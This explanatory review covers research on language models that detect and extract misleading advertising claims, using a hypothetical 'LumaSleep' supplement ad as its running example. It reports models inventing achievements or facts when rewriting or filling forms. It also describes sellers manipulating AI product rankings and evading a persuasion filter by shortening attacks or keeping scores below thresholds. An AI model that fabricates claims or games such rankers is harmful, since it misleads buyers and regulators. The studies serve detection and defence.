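Chuang and colleagues consider the scoring quite robust when the rewriting changes only the style. Under the strictest limits, the average rating rose by only 0.24 points. But the rewriting still closed about a third of the gap in ratings and a quarter of the gap in pairwise comparisons, which would make the leaders harder for a buyer or investor to pick out. Pairwise comparisons were more robust mainly because the gap was larger to begin with.

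With no limits on its rewriting, the model could invent achievements. One company had written that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. The rewritten answer added that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction. Nothing in the new text shows that this is false, and Chuang and colleagues argue that a scoring model can't reasonably be expected to detect it.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the rewriting fooled the model. The scoring prompt covered clarity and specificity as well as content, so a clearer answer deserved a somewhat higher score. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes invented facts when told not to, which makes the two middle rows hard to interpret. It never had to judge whether an answer was misleading. A model that gives a polished answer a high score might still detect the exaggeration if asked directly, as the models in Yun and colleagues' test of medical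 spin partly did.

### Checking marketing against a rulebook

A company's legal team may have hundreds of rules to apply to each advertisement. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a two-step system developed at the bank Capital One. The first step compares a draft email with 460 rules and selects the 50 most similar in meaning. On average, these include 89% of the rules that apply. In the second step, a small language model checks the draft against each of the 50 rules and explains any violation it finds.

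One sample draft offers a bank account with "no monthly maintenance fees for the first six months". The rule for this case requires the bank to disclose any fees and give the date when a waived fee will start. The offer is much like LumaSleep's £9 first month, and a model can check it against the rule without knowing the bank's intentions.

To train and test the second step, Purpura and colleagues had a model make minimal changes to compliant drafts so that they broke a rule, and then repair them. This produced similar texts with different correct answers, which makes it harder for a model to pass by recognising a style. The best version, based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, found 74% of the violations and was right in 66.5% of all cases, where guessing would score 50%. Most other versions did little better than chance. One found 92% of the violations but was right only 50% of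 the time, because it flagged nearly everything.

Half of the test cases contained a violation, which makes the results look more useful than they would be in practice. The best model's scores imply that it also flagged about 41% of the compliant cases. If $\pi$ is the share of checks that involve a real violation, the share of its warnings that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.74\,\pi}{0.74\,\pi + 0.41\,(1-\pi)}$$

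This is 64% when $\pi$ is one half, but under 4% when $\pi$ is 2%. If the false alarm rate held for all 50 selected rules, an email that complied with all of them would produce about 20 false alarms.

Much larger models would probably do better. The ASA's alcohol trial used one that the ASA called state of the art, and 40% of its warnings were useful even though breaches were rare. Purpura and colleagues also improved their small model considerably by changing its training. Its accuracy was 54.7% when training rewarded correct answers and the right format, and 66.5% when training rewarded the right format and explanations that resembled the reference ones. But another model wrote the test drafts and their answers, so the 66.5% may not hold for real marketing and legal decisions.

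### Advertisements that hide what they are

Some advertisements mislead by looking like independent opinion. In ASA and CAP's figures for 2025, 34% of the influencer ads that experts reviewed on Instagram and TikTok had no disclosure, and another 9% had an unclear one. An extractor misled by such an ad would record a paid recommendation as a customer's own view.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia et al., 2025) tested three small models on 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands. These were 592 disclosed ads, 127 undisclosed ads and 424 ordinary posts. With labels such as "#ad" removed, the best model identified the ads with an F1 of 0.93. Scores fell by more than 10 points on 95 posts that human experts had found ambiguous.

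The F1 of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that called every post mentioning another account an advertisement would have scored 0.92. About 91% of the disclosed ads and 94% of the undisclosed ones contained such a mention, compared with 13% of the ordinary posts. The rule would have found 657 of the 719 ads and wrongly flagged 54 ordinary posts. The models may have used subtler evidence too, and they held up much better on the ambiguous posts than a word-counting program did. But the overall score doesn't show that they can recognise a sponsored post that doesn't mention the brand's account.

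Models also struggled to justify their answers. Two assistants with legal training looked for errors in 420 explanations. They found no legal citation in 29% and an unclear one in 21%. Most of the explanations without a citation came from prompts that named the Dutch advertising codes without quoting them. When the prompt included the text of the codes, only 1% to 6% of explanations lacked a citation. For undisclosed ads, up to 29% of explanations pointed to the wrong evidence of sponsorship.

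Adding the legal text made the explanations more helpful but didn't consistently improve detection. With GPT-5 nano, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.90. Gui and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on what they learned about promotional language in training than on the rules in the prompt. A senior legal scholar on the team examined four explanations and compared them to the work of a poorly performing first-year law student. Regulators have to defend their decisions, so a correct label with a bad explanation may be of limited use to them.

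Advertisers can also change their style to avoid detection. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* tested this with ads that language models had inserted into chatbot answers. It trained seven detectors on one set of ads, then tested them on ads for the same products in other styles, some written by newer models. MiniLM, a small model that classified sentences in pairs, found 94% of the ads from the original set, but only 63% of those in which newer models promoted the product covertly and gave rational reasons for choosing it. A simpler program based only on which words appeared dropped from 91% to 43%.

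The best detector, a version of ModernBERT that labels each word in the context of the whole answer, found at least 98.8% of the ads in every style. But it was much less reliable at extracting their content. When it had to mark exactly which words referred to the product, which referred to the advertiser and which formed the rest of the ad, its F1 fell from 0.80 on the familiar ads to 0.69 on the covert, rational ones from newer models.

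Both results may depend on how the ads were added to the answers. A model inserted each ad after the answer was complete, which could leave a noticeable break in the text. Ads that a chatbot blended in while writing the answer might be harder to find.

### Is deception visible in the words?

For decades, researchers have looked for signs of lying in language, such as fewer uses of "I" or fewer sensory details. Programs that use these signs have often scored well. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) argue that many of these successes come from accidental patterns in the test data, and that text may contain no reliable signs of deception.

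They define a text as deceptive when its author doesn't believe what it claims, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth, but writes the opposite to appear educated, is being deceptive while stating a fact. To build a test from this definition, they asked people to write arguments for given statements and to report whether they agreed with them. An argument counted as deceptive if its author disagreed with the statement. Because arguing for something can change a person's mind, later participants reported their beliefs before and after writing.

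In the German and English collections of arguments in DEFABEL, the usual signs of lying had almost no relationship with deception. In other collections, some signs were weakly related to deception, but which ones varied by collection. Models that did well on older collections performed close to chance on DEFABEL. Language models called most of the arguments truthful, and larger models were no less biased. Asking them to reason step by step shifted the bias towards calling arguments deceptive. In their explanations, the models often treated factual accuracy or a personal opinion as evidence of honesty.

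This is strong evidence against using style to detect dishonest sellers. Advertisements are probably even harder to judge this way, because professionals write them and can revise them many times. A seller can also have a model rewrite the text. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, such rewriting made most invented stories pass as true.

But an advertisement can mislead even when the seller believes it. LumaSleep's owner may believe that the product works, but "clinically tested" would still mislead buyers if the trial had found no benefit. Under advertising law, too, whether an advertisement is misleading depends on what the audience is likely to believe. DEFABEL's results therefore show only that a model probably can't infer from the text what the writer believed, not that it can't find misleading wording.

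A model also cannot detect a false claim from the advertisement alone when true claims are worded identically, whether or not the seller believes the claim. Suppose that 100 supplements use the same advertisement, including the phrase "clinically proven", and that 30 of them have no such proof. A model that reads only the advertisement cannot separate the 30 from the 70. Its most accurate strategy is to accept the claim every time, which is right 70% of the time but catches none of the false claims. A better model wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show which supplements have proof.

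### When the text is enough

Whether a model can detect a misleading advertisement depends on what it has to compare the advertisement with:

| Problem | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote contradicts the headline's impression | LumaSleep: "From £9 a month", then £24 | The complete advertisement |
| Required statement is missing | Alcohol-free beer with no alcohol strength given | The advertisement and the rule |
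| Forbidden claim | "Gentle on the Waistline" for an alcoholic drink | The advertisement and the rule |
| Condition appears too late | 12-month term shown only at the checkout | The pages a buyer sees before paying |
| Claim lacks support | "Best price" guarantee | Evidence about prices |
| Product differs from its advertisement | Game ad with gameplay that isn't in the game | The game |

The last three examples come from ASA rulings. Osborne Clarke's *ASA trials AI monitoring of ads at scale in the alcohol industry* lists the decisions on the 12-month subscription and on a price guarantee from the ticket seller Trainline, which the ASA treated as an unsubstantiated claim to offer the lowest price. Mobilegamer.biz's *Fake mobile game ads* (2026) reports that the ASA banned ads from King, Scopely and two other companies because the gameplay they showed didn't reflect the real games. A model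 would find nothing wrong with one of those ads unless it had information about the game.

LumaSleep's price is different because the advertisement contains all the information needed to detect the problem. A model can calculate the difference between the yearly cost the headline suggests and the one in the footnote, without guessing whether the seller is honest. It can also check "up to 50% faster" against the baseline given in the claim's footnote.

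An advertisement can have such a gap without being misleading. Many honest sellers offer a cheap first month, and stating the later price clearly next to the £9 might prevent any false belief. Whether the advertisement misleads depends partly on the size and position of the footnote, which a plain-text copy of the page usually doesn't preserve. Flagging every introductory offer would produce many false alarms, but the gap is still a good reason to show the advertisement to a person.

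Models may also fail to use evidence they have been given. In Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 usually kept its judgment even when a later remark cancelled an implication. None of the tests of advertising described here measured how often models notice that a footnote undermines a headline. A contrast set could measure this, using footnotes that either confirm or contradict what the headline suggests.

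## What would extraction that resists deception need?

An extractor that resists deceptive wording would keep the advertiser's exact words, attach each condition to the claim it limits, and leave a field empty when the text doesn't settle it. Researchers have tested several of these steps on clinical answers, biographies, support tickets and other text, but none of the tests described here combined all the steps or used deceptive advertisements. Even an extractor that did all of this would accept a lie stated without qualification unless it also checked evidence outside the advertisement.

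A full pipeline could have nine steps, which a company could also adopt one at a time:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Copy the exact source words for each field | Tested on clinical answers |
| 2. Record the advertiser as the source | Proposal; source labels did little in tests of agent memory |
| 3. Give qualifiers, comparators and conditions their own fields | Tested on biographies and short factual claims |
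| 4. Join footnotes to the claims they limit | Proposal |
| 5. Store implied claims separately | Partly tested, on chatbot answers |
| 6. Leave fields empty where the text is silent | Tested on social media posts and support tickets |
| 7. Convert prices and percentages to one form | Tested on advice, not on extraction |
| 8. Check important claims against an independent source | Tested with customer reviews |
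| 9. Send conflicts to a person | In use at the ASA for screening; a proposal for extraction |

### Exact words and their source

If every field needs a quotation, a program can catch invented phrases by searching for them in the source. "Clinically proven" doesn't appear in the LumaSleep advertisement, so that entry would fail. Most current models can supply the quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Eleven models did so for over 90% of their claims. The other three were small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so for 56.5%.

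A genuine quotation may not support the claim it is cited for. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but an automated judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Most of Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim, and the missing support was often elsewhere in the guidelines. Searching the same material again for better quotations raised the share of Opus 5's claims that were fully supported to 85.1%.

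Quoting only part of a sentence is especially risky with advertisements. "50% faster" appears word for word in LumaSleep's text, so it would pass the search even though "up to" is missing. A safer rule would require the extractor to copy the whole sentence, including any footnote marker.

The search also has to cover the same text the model read. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plants and animals in which about 246,000 records drew their evidence from fields that the check didn't search. Those quotations could never match, even when genuine.

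Looser matching tolerates small copying errors but may let important changes through. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes a company's system for financial documents. If the system can't find a quotation, it searches for the number alone, then for a passage containing more than 55% of the quotation's words. "Clinically proven LumaSleep" shares two of its three words with the advertisement, so it would pass this test and reach the final check, which compares characters.

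Agand's system also rejects a value if too few of the words in the field's name appear in the source. This can stop a model from putting a real number in an invented field. However, if the comparison counted only exact matches, it would reject £9 as LumaSleep's "monthly price", because the advertisement contains neither "monthly" nor "price".

A sentence copied word for word may make little sense on its own. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite sentences from 13,106 fact-checking articles so that they stood alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. With Llama 3.3 70B, the rewrites raised a standard search score from 0.43 to 0.59 and the F1 for judging whether claims were true from 0.68 to 0.74. A LumaSleep record could keep "From £9 a month.\*\*" as evidence and add "LumaSleep costs £9 for the first month of a 12-month plan"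 for searching.

The second step, naming the advertiser as the source, is easy because software can usually take the name from the seller's account. It may achieve little alone, since the source of a claim made no difference to most models' output in Kwon's tests. But it would prevent a record from naming sleep experts as the source of LumaSleep's claim to be "No. 1 with sleep experts", which would make the seller's boast look like an independent endorsement.

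### Qualifiers and footnotes

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, tested a format that stores a basic fact with separate qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes a fact about France's population, with one qualifier for the date and another for the exclusion. In general, a fact with $m$ qualifiers has the form

$$\big((\text{subject}, \text{relation}, \text{object}),\ \{(q_i, v_i)\}_{i=1}^{m}\big)$$

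where $q_i$ names the type of qualifier and $v_i$ gives its value. LumaSleep's 50% could have three qualifiers: a limit ("up to"), a comparator ("no supplement") and the evidence ("pilot study, 24 adults").

This format lets a checker mark one qualifier wrong without rejecting the rest. A fact with $m$ qualifiers counts as $m+1$ units, and the score is the share of distinct units that the evidence supports. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, these scores were closer to human ratings than those of two other formats, whichever of five models was used. The advantage was small, with an average error of about 0.08 versus 0.09 for the others.

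The score measures only whether the recorded units are correct, so an extractor may lose nothing by leaving out a comparator. A test on advertisements should also count missing qualifiers. Splitting a claim can also make checking less accurate. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied the evidence for short claims, models did better when they judged each claim whole. Splitting lowered F1 from 86.2 to 85.9 for the largest model and from 87.6 to 83.5 for a smaller one. A record should therefore keep the full sentence alongside the separate fields.

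Numbers need a label as well. Agand's system sorts them into actual values, limits and formulas. If a loan agreement says that a debt ratio must not exceed 3.50, the system adds "[Limit]" to the name of the measure so that later programs don't treat 3.50 as the company's actual ratio. For advertisements, the "limit" label would have to distinguish a maximum, such as LumaSleep's 50%, from a minimum, such as its £9. Most of the work would be in the catalogue, where someone would have to update every program that expects a plain number.

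Splitting text into blocks can separate a claim from its footnote before the model processes either. Agand gives the example of a table row that refers to "Note 12" when the note is in the next block. The system uses blocks of up to about 3,000 characters and repeats the last 300 characters of each at the start of the next. LumaSleep's whole advertisement would fit in one block, but on a long product page a price could be thousands of characters away from its footnote, too far for the overlap to help.

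Before splitting the page, a simple program could match each asterisk to its footnote and copy the footnote next to the claim. This is only a proposal, and it wouldn't work on pages that have no markers or show the condition only at checkout. Matching the markers would also show which claims a footnote doesn't cover. LumaSleep's single asterisk follows "50% faster", so the pilot study applies to that claim. It's unclear from the advertisement whether "clinically tested" refers to the same study.

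### Implied claims and ambiguous sentences

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft system that splits chatbot answers into claims for fact-checkers. Claimify first removes unverifiable content. A model then looks for words that could refer to several things and for sentences with more than one grammatical reading. If readers probably wouldn't agree on the meaning even in context, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

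Claimify turns the remaining sentences into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show readers which words weren't in the source sentence.

In a test on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, an automated check found that 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source. Another method, DnD, scored 89% but captured slightly more of the verifiable content (92% against 88%). Metropolitansky and Larson didn't measure how accurately Claimify recognises ambiguity, the ability that matters most for deceptive wording.

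An advertising extractor should keep ambiguous sentences, mark them as ambiguous and list the likely readings. Discarding them makes sense for fact-checking, but in advertising it would let sellers hide claims by making them vague. For example, "No. 1 with sleep experts" could refer to recommendations, sales or a survey score. If the extractor dropped the sentence, a regulator relying on its output would never see the claim.

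Extraction also needs a separate field for implied claims. Brackets hold details that the context supports, but LumaSleep's text only implies that a trial found a benefit. The new field should cover only claims about cost, effectiveness and endorsements, and link each one to the words that imply it. Most of the effort would probably go into labelling advertisements to train a model to fill the field reliably.

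### Leaving a field empty

A form can push a model into inventing an answer. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models a series of social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. The correct answer was that the post didn't show this. Usman kept the question the same and changed only the format of the answer. The table shows how often models invented a reaction:

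| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

When the form's fields were required, Haiku avoided inventing answers only by refusing to fill in the form, which would break an automated system. An instruction not to infer people's feelings had no effect on four of six models when the fields were required.

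The type of field also mattered. In a second test, which used support tickets for calls without transcripts, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list and invented one all 20 times. It never invented a quotation for the free-text field, where it could write that none was available. A LumaSleep form that offered only "positive" and "negative" as trial results would be risky. Adding "not stated" is easy and seems to work well with some models. It need not make models too cautious, since all four commercial models filled in the required fields correctly when the ticket included a transcript.

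Cheaper models may not use the "insufficient evidence" option. Usman tested five open models with software that forced them to follow the form, and none chose it for any of the three most important fields. With such models, a program could blank every entry that lacks a supporting quotation, but none of these studies tested that combination. LumaSleep's text might also be harder for models than Usman's posts, because it hints at a good result, while the posts give no evidence.

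It also helps to distinguish a field marked empty from one missing from the output, because the model may have skipped the missing one. Ferguson and Pennington make this distinction when they score extraction.

### Converting prices and percentages

Models can give different advice when the same probability is worded differently. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on decisions in health, finance, careers and law. One version might give an 80% chance of success, and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models answered yes, no or uncertain, and the wording changed their answer in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain".

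A follow-up tested two remedies on three models. With neither, the wording changed 34.2% of answers. Stating both probabilities in a common format reduced this to 6.7%, close to the 7.1% of answers that changed when the models were asked the same question again. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced it only to 22.8%. Reformatting the data therefore worked better than warning the model, though the follow-up had only 32 scenarios and tested advice rather than extraction.

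If LumaSleep's £24 price is monthly, the first-year cost is £273, an average of £22.75 a month. The record should state that assumption, and ordinary code should do the arithmetic, as it does in Agand's system. But code can't correct a wrong input. If the extractor missed the footnote, the code would calculate a first-year cost of £108.

"50% faster" has no single correct conversion. If it describes speed, an increase of a fraction $r$ shortens the time by

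$$1-\frac{1}{1+r}=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the time falls by one third on this reading and by half on the other. The record should give both readings and keep the words "up to". Choosing only the more flattering reading would introduce an error that is not in the ad's wording.

### A second source and a person

*PRAISE* (Qidwai, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that compares sellers' descriptions with customer reviews. A model extracts factual details from each review, then labels each detail as matching the description, partly matching it, contradicting it or missing from it. The researchers checked its results by hand on about 90 Amazon products. Only seven of roughly 237 errors in the comparison step involved the "contradictory" label, which is encouraging but doesn't show what share of real contradictions the system found.

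Extracting facts from the reviews was harder. The model included irrelevant information 403 times, and precision ranged from 0.23 for books to 0.72 for arts and crafts. The method also requires many model calls, two per review plus one for the product, so a product with eight reviews needs 17.

The right second source depends on the claim. Reviews might reveal that LumaSleep charged customers £24 in the second month, and the checkout page could confirm it, but showing that the supplement works would require the trial report. An accurate second source can be very effective, as the staff directory was in Kwon's test, but checking takes extra resources, so it is sensible to check only claims about price, effectiveness and endorsements.

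After all these steps, the record might look like this, with LumaSleep's advertisement as the source of every claim:

| Exact words | Conditions | Implied claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clinically tested LumaSleep." | Test and result not stated | A trial showed that it works | Find the trial report |
| "Fall asleep up to 50% faster.\*" | Maximum; versus no supplement; pilot study, 24 adults | Users typically fall asleep in half the time | Find the trial report; meaning of "faster" unclear |
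| "No. 1 with sleep experts." | Basis not stated | Specialists prefer it to rival products | Ask for the basis of the ranking |
| "From £9 a month.\*\*" | First month of a 12-month plan, then £24 | A year costs £108 | Calculated cost is £273; confirm at the checkout and send to a person |

A person reviews the price because the implied and calculated costs conflict. The reviewer can check the original page and judge whether the footnote is clear enough. The main drawback is the time this takes. If 1% of a million advertisements had such a conflict and each took five minutes to review, the shop's reviewers would need more than 800 hours.

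### Screening for persuasive text

Another way to choose advertisements for review is to score how hard they try to persuade. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, built a system to stop sellers from manipulating AI product rankings. A model rates each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, popularity claims, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. If $s_j$ are the ratings, $w_j$ their weights and $m$ the highest rating, the total is

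$$S=\max\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j s_j,\ b(m)\Big)$$

where $b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6(m-0.65)$ when $m$ is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. The system flags listings that score 0.55 or more. In practice, a single device rated 0.8 is enough, because it gives a score of 0.59.

In the main test, GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks as long additions to product listings and web pages, and kept revising them until they ranked well. The system caught 89.6% of the attacks that imitated careful reasoning and 96.2% of those that imitated reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. GPT-4o mini also ranked the products and rated the text, which may have made detection easier. TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system, is listed among the paper's affiliations.

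LumaSleep would probably pass, because the system detects forceful selling and LumaSleep misleads with a few short phrases and a footnote. If the model rated it 0.5 for authority, 0.4 for popularity, 0.3 for comparison and 0 for the rest, its score with Yu and colleagues' weights would be 0.265, less than half the threshold. A high score is therefore a reason to send an advertisement to a reviewer, but advertisements with low scores can still mislead.

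Developers could also train the extractor to notice subtle differences in wording. In contrastive training, a model learns to represent texts with the same label similarly and texts with different labels differently. Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, used it on companies' sustainability reports, where the labels distinguish actions that a company has carried out, actions it plans and statements too vague to classify. For a text $a$ with matching examples $p_k$ and non-matching examples $n_m$, training reduces

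$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,p_k)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,p_k)/\tau}+\sum_m e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,n_m)/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two representations and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest examples count. The loss falls as the matching texts move closer to $a$ and the others move away.

Braun and colleagues combined this with a second objective, which used the order of the three labels, and tested the result on topics absent from training. The average F1 of T5, an older model, rose from 44.7 to 49.0. In their results, four of the five larger models did worse on the new topics, although they conclude that larger models improved without losing accuracy on them. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 42.9 to 40.0. All five improved on the full dataset, where the topics weren't new. An extractor trained on pairs such as "tested" and "proven"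 might likewise learn those phrases well but miss new ones.

### What would still get through

A false claim can pass every textual check. If LumaSleep falsely advertised "clinically proven in a trial of 2,000 adults", the extractor could copy the words exactly, name the seller and find no conflict with a footnote. Only evidence about the trial could expose the lie. Persuasion scores wouldn't help much. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a model rewrote product listings, and their system flagged only 2.7% of those with added statistics and 2.1% of those made to sound more authoritative, but 70% of those with added expert quotations.

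Advertisers can also adapt to a filter. Yu and colleagues simulated this by shortening the attacks to the length of an honest description. Without the filter, the shortened attacks put their product in the top three 17.5% to 19% of the time, down from 51%. The filter barely lowered that rate, to between 15% and 19%. A lower threshold reduced one version's success to 5.4% but doubled the share of honest texts flagged, to 2.5%. The attackers in these tests didn't know how the filter worked. A seller who did could keep every device just below the 0.8 threshold, and Yu and colleagues leave a full test of such sellers to future work.

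A seller could try to evade the pipeline by removing the asterisks or moving a condition to another page. Copying exact words is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on recognising a known trick, and the record keeps whatever wording the seller used so that someone can examine it later.

Treating every advertisement with suspicion would hurt honest sellers. If 1% of 100,000 listings were manipulative and the system performed as it did in the main test, it would catch about 930 of the 1,000 manipulative listings but also flag about 1,190 honest ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. A prompt about the seller's motives needs fewer resources, but it only modestly improved models' vigilance on YouTube sponsorships.

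Another option is to rewrite every listing in neutral language, and sanitising the text made rankings more stable in FramingBench. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, neutral rewriting blocked most attacks but pushed 4.0% of all honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for their system. Rewriting would also rule out the first step of the pipeline, because an extractor given only the rewritten text can't copy what the advertiser wrote.

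The seller may have planted the second source. SearchGEO's fake pages were more convincing when several seemed to agree, so counting sources can make the problem worse. The check needs a source that the seller couldn't have written or paid for, such as a regulator's register or an independently published trial. Many honest new brands won't have one, so the record should mark their claims as "not independently confirmed" rather than false.
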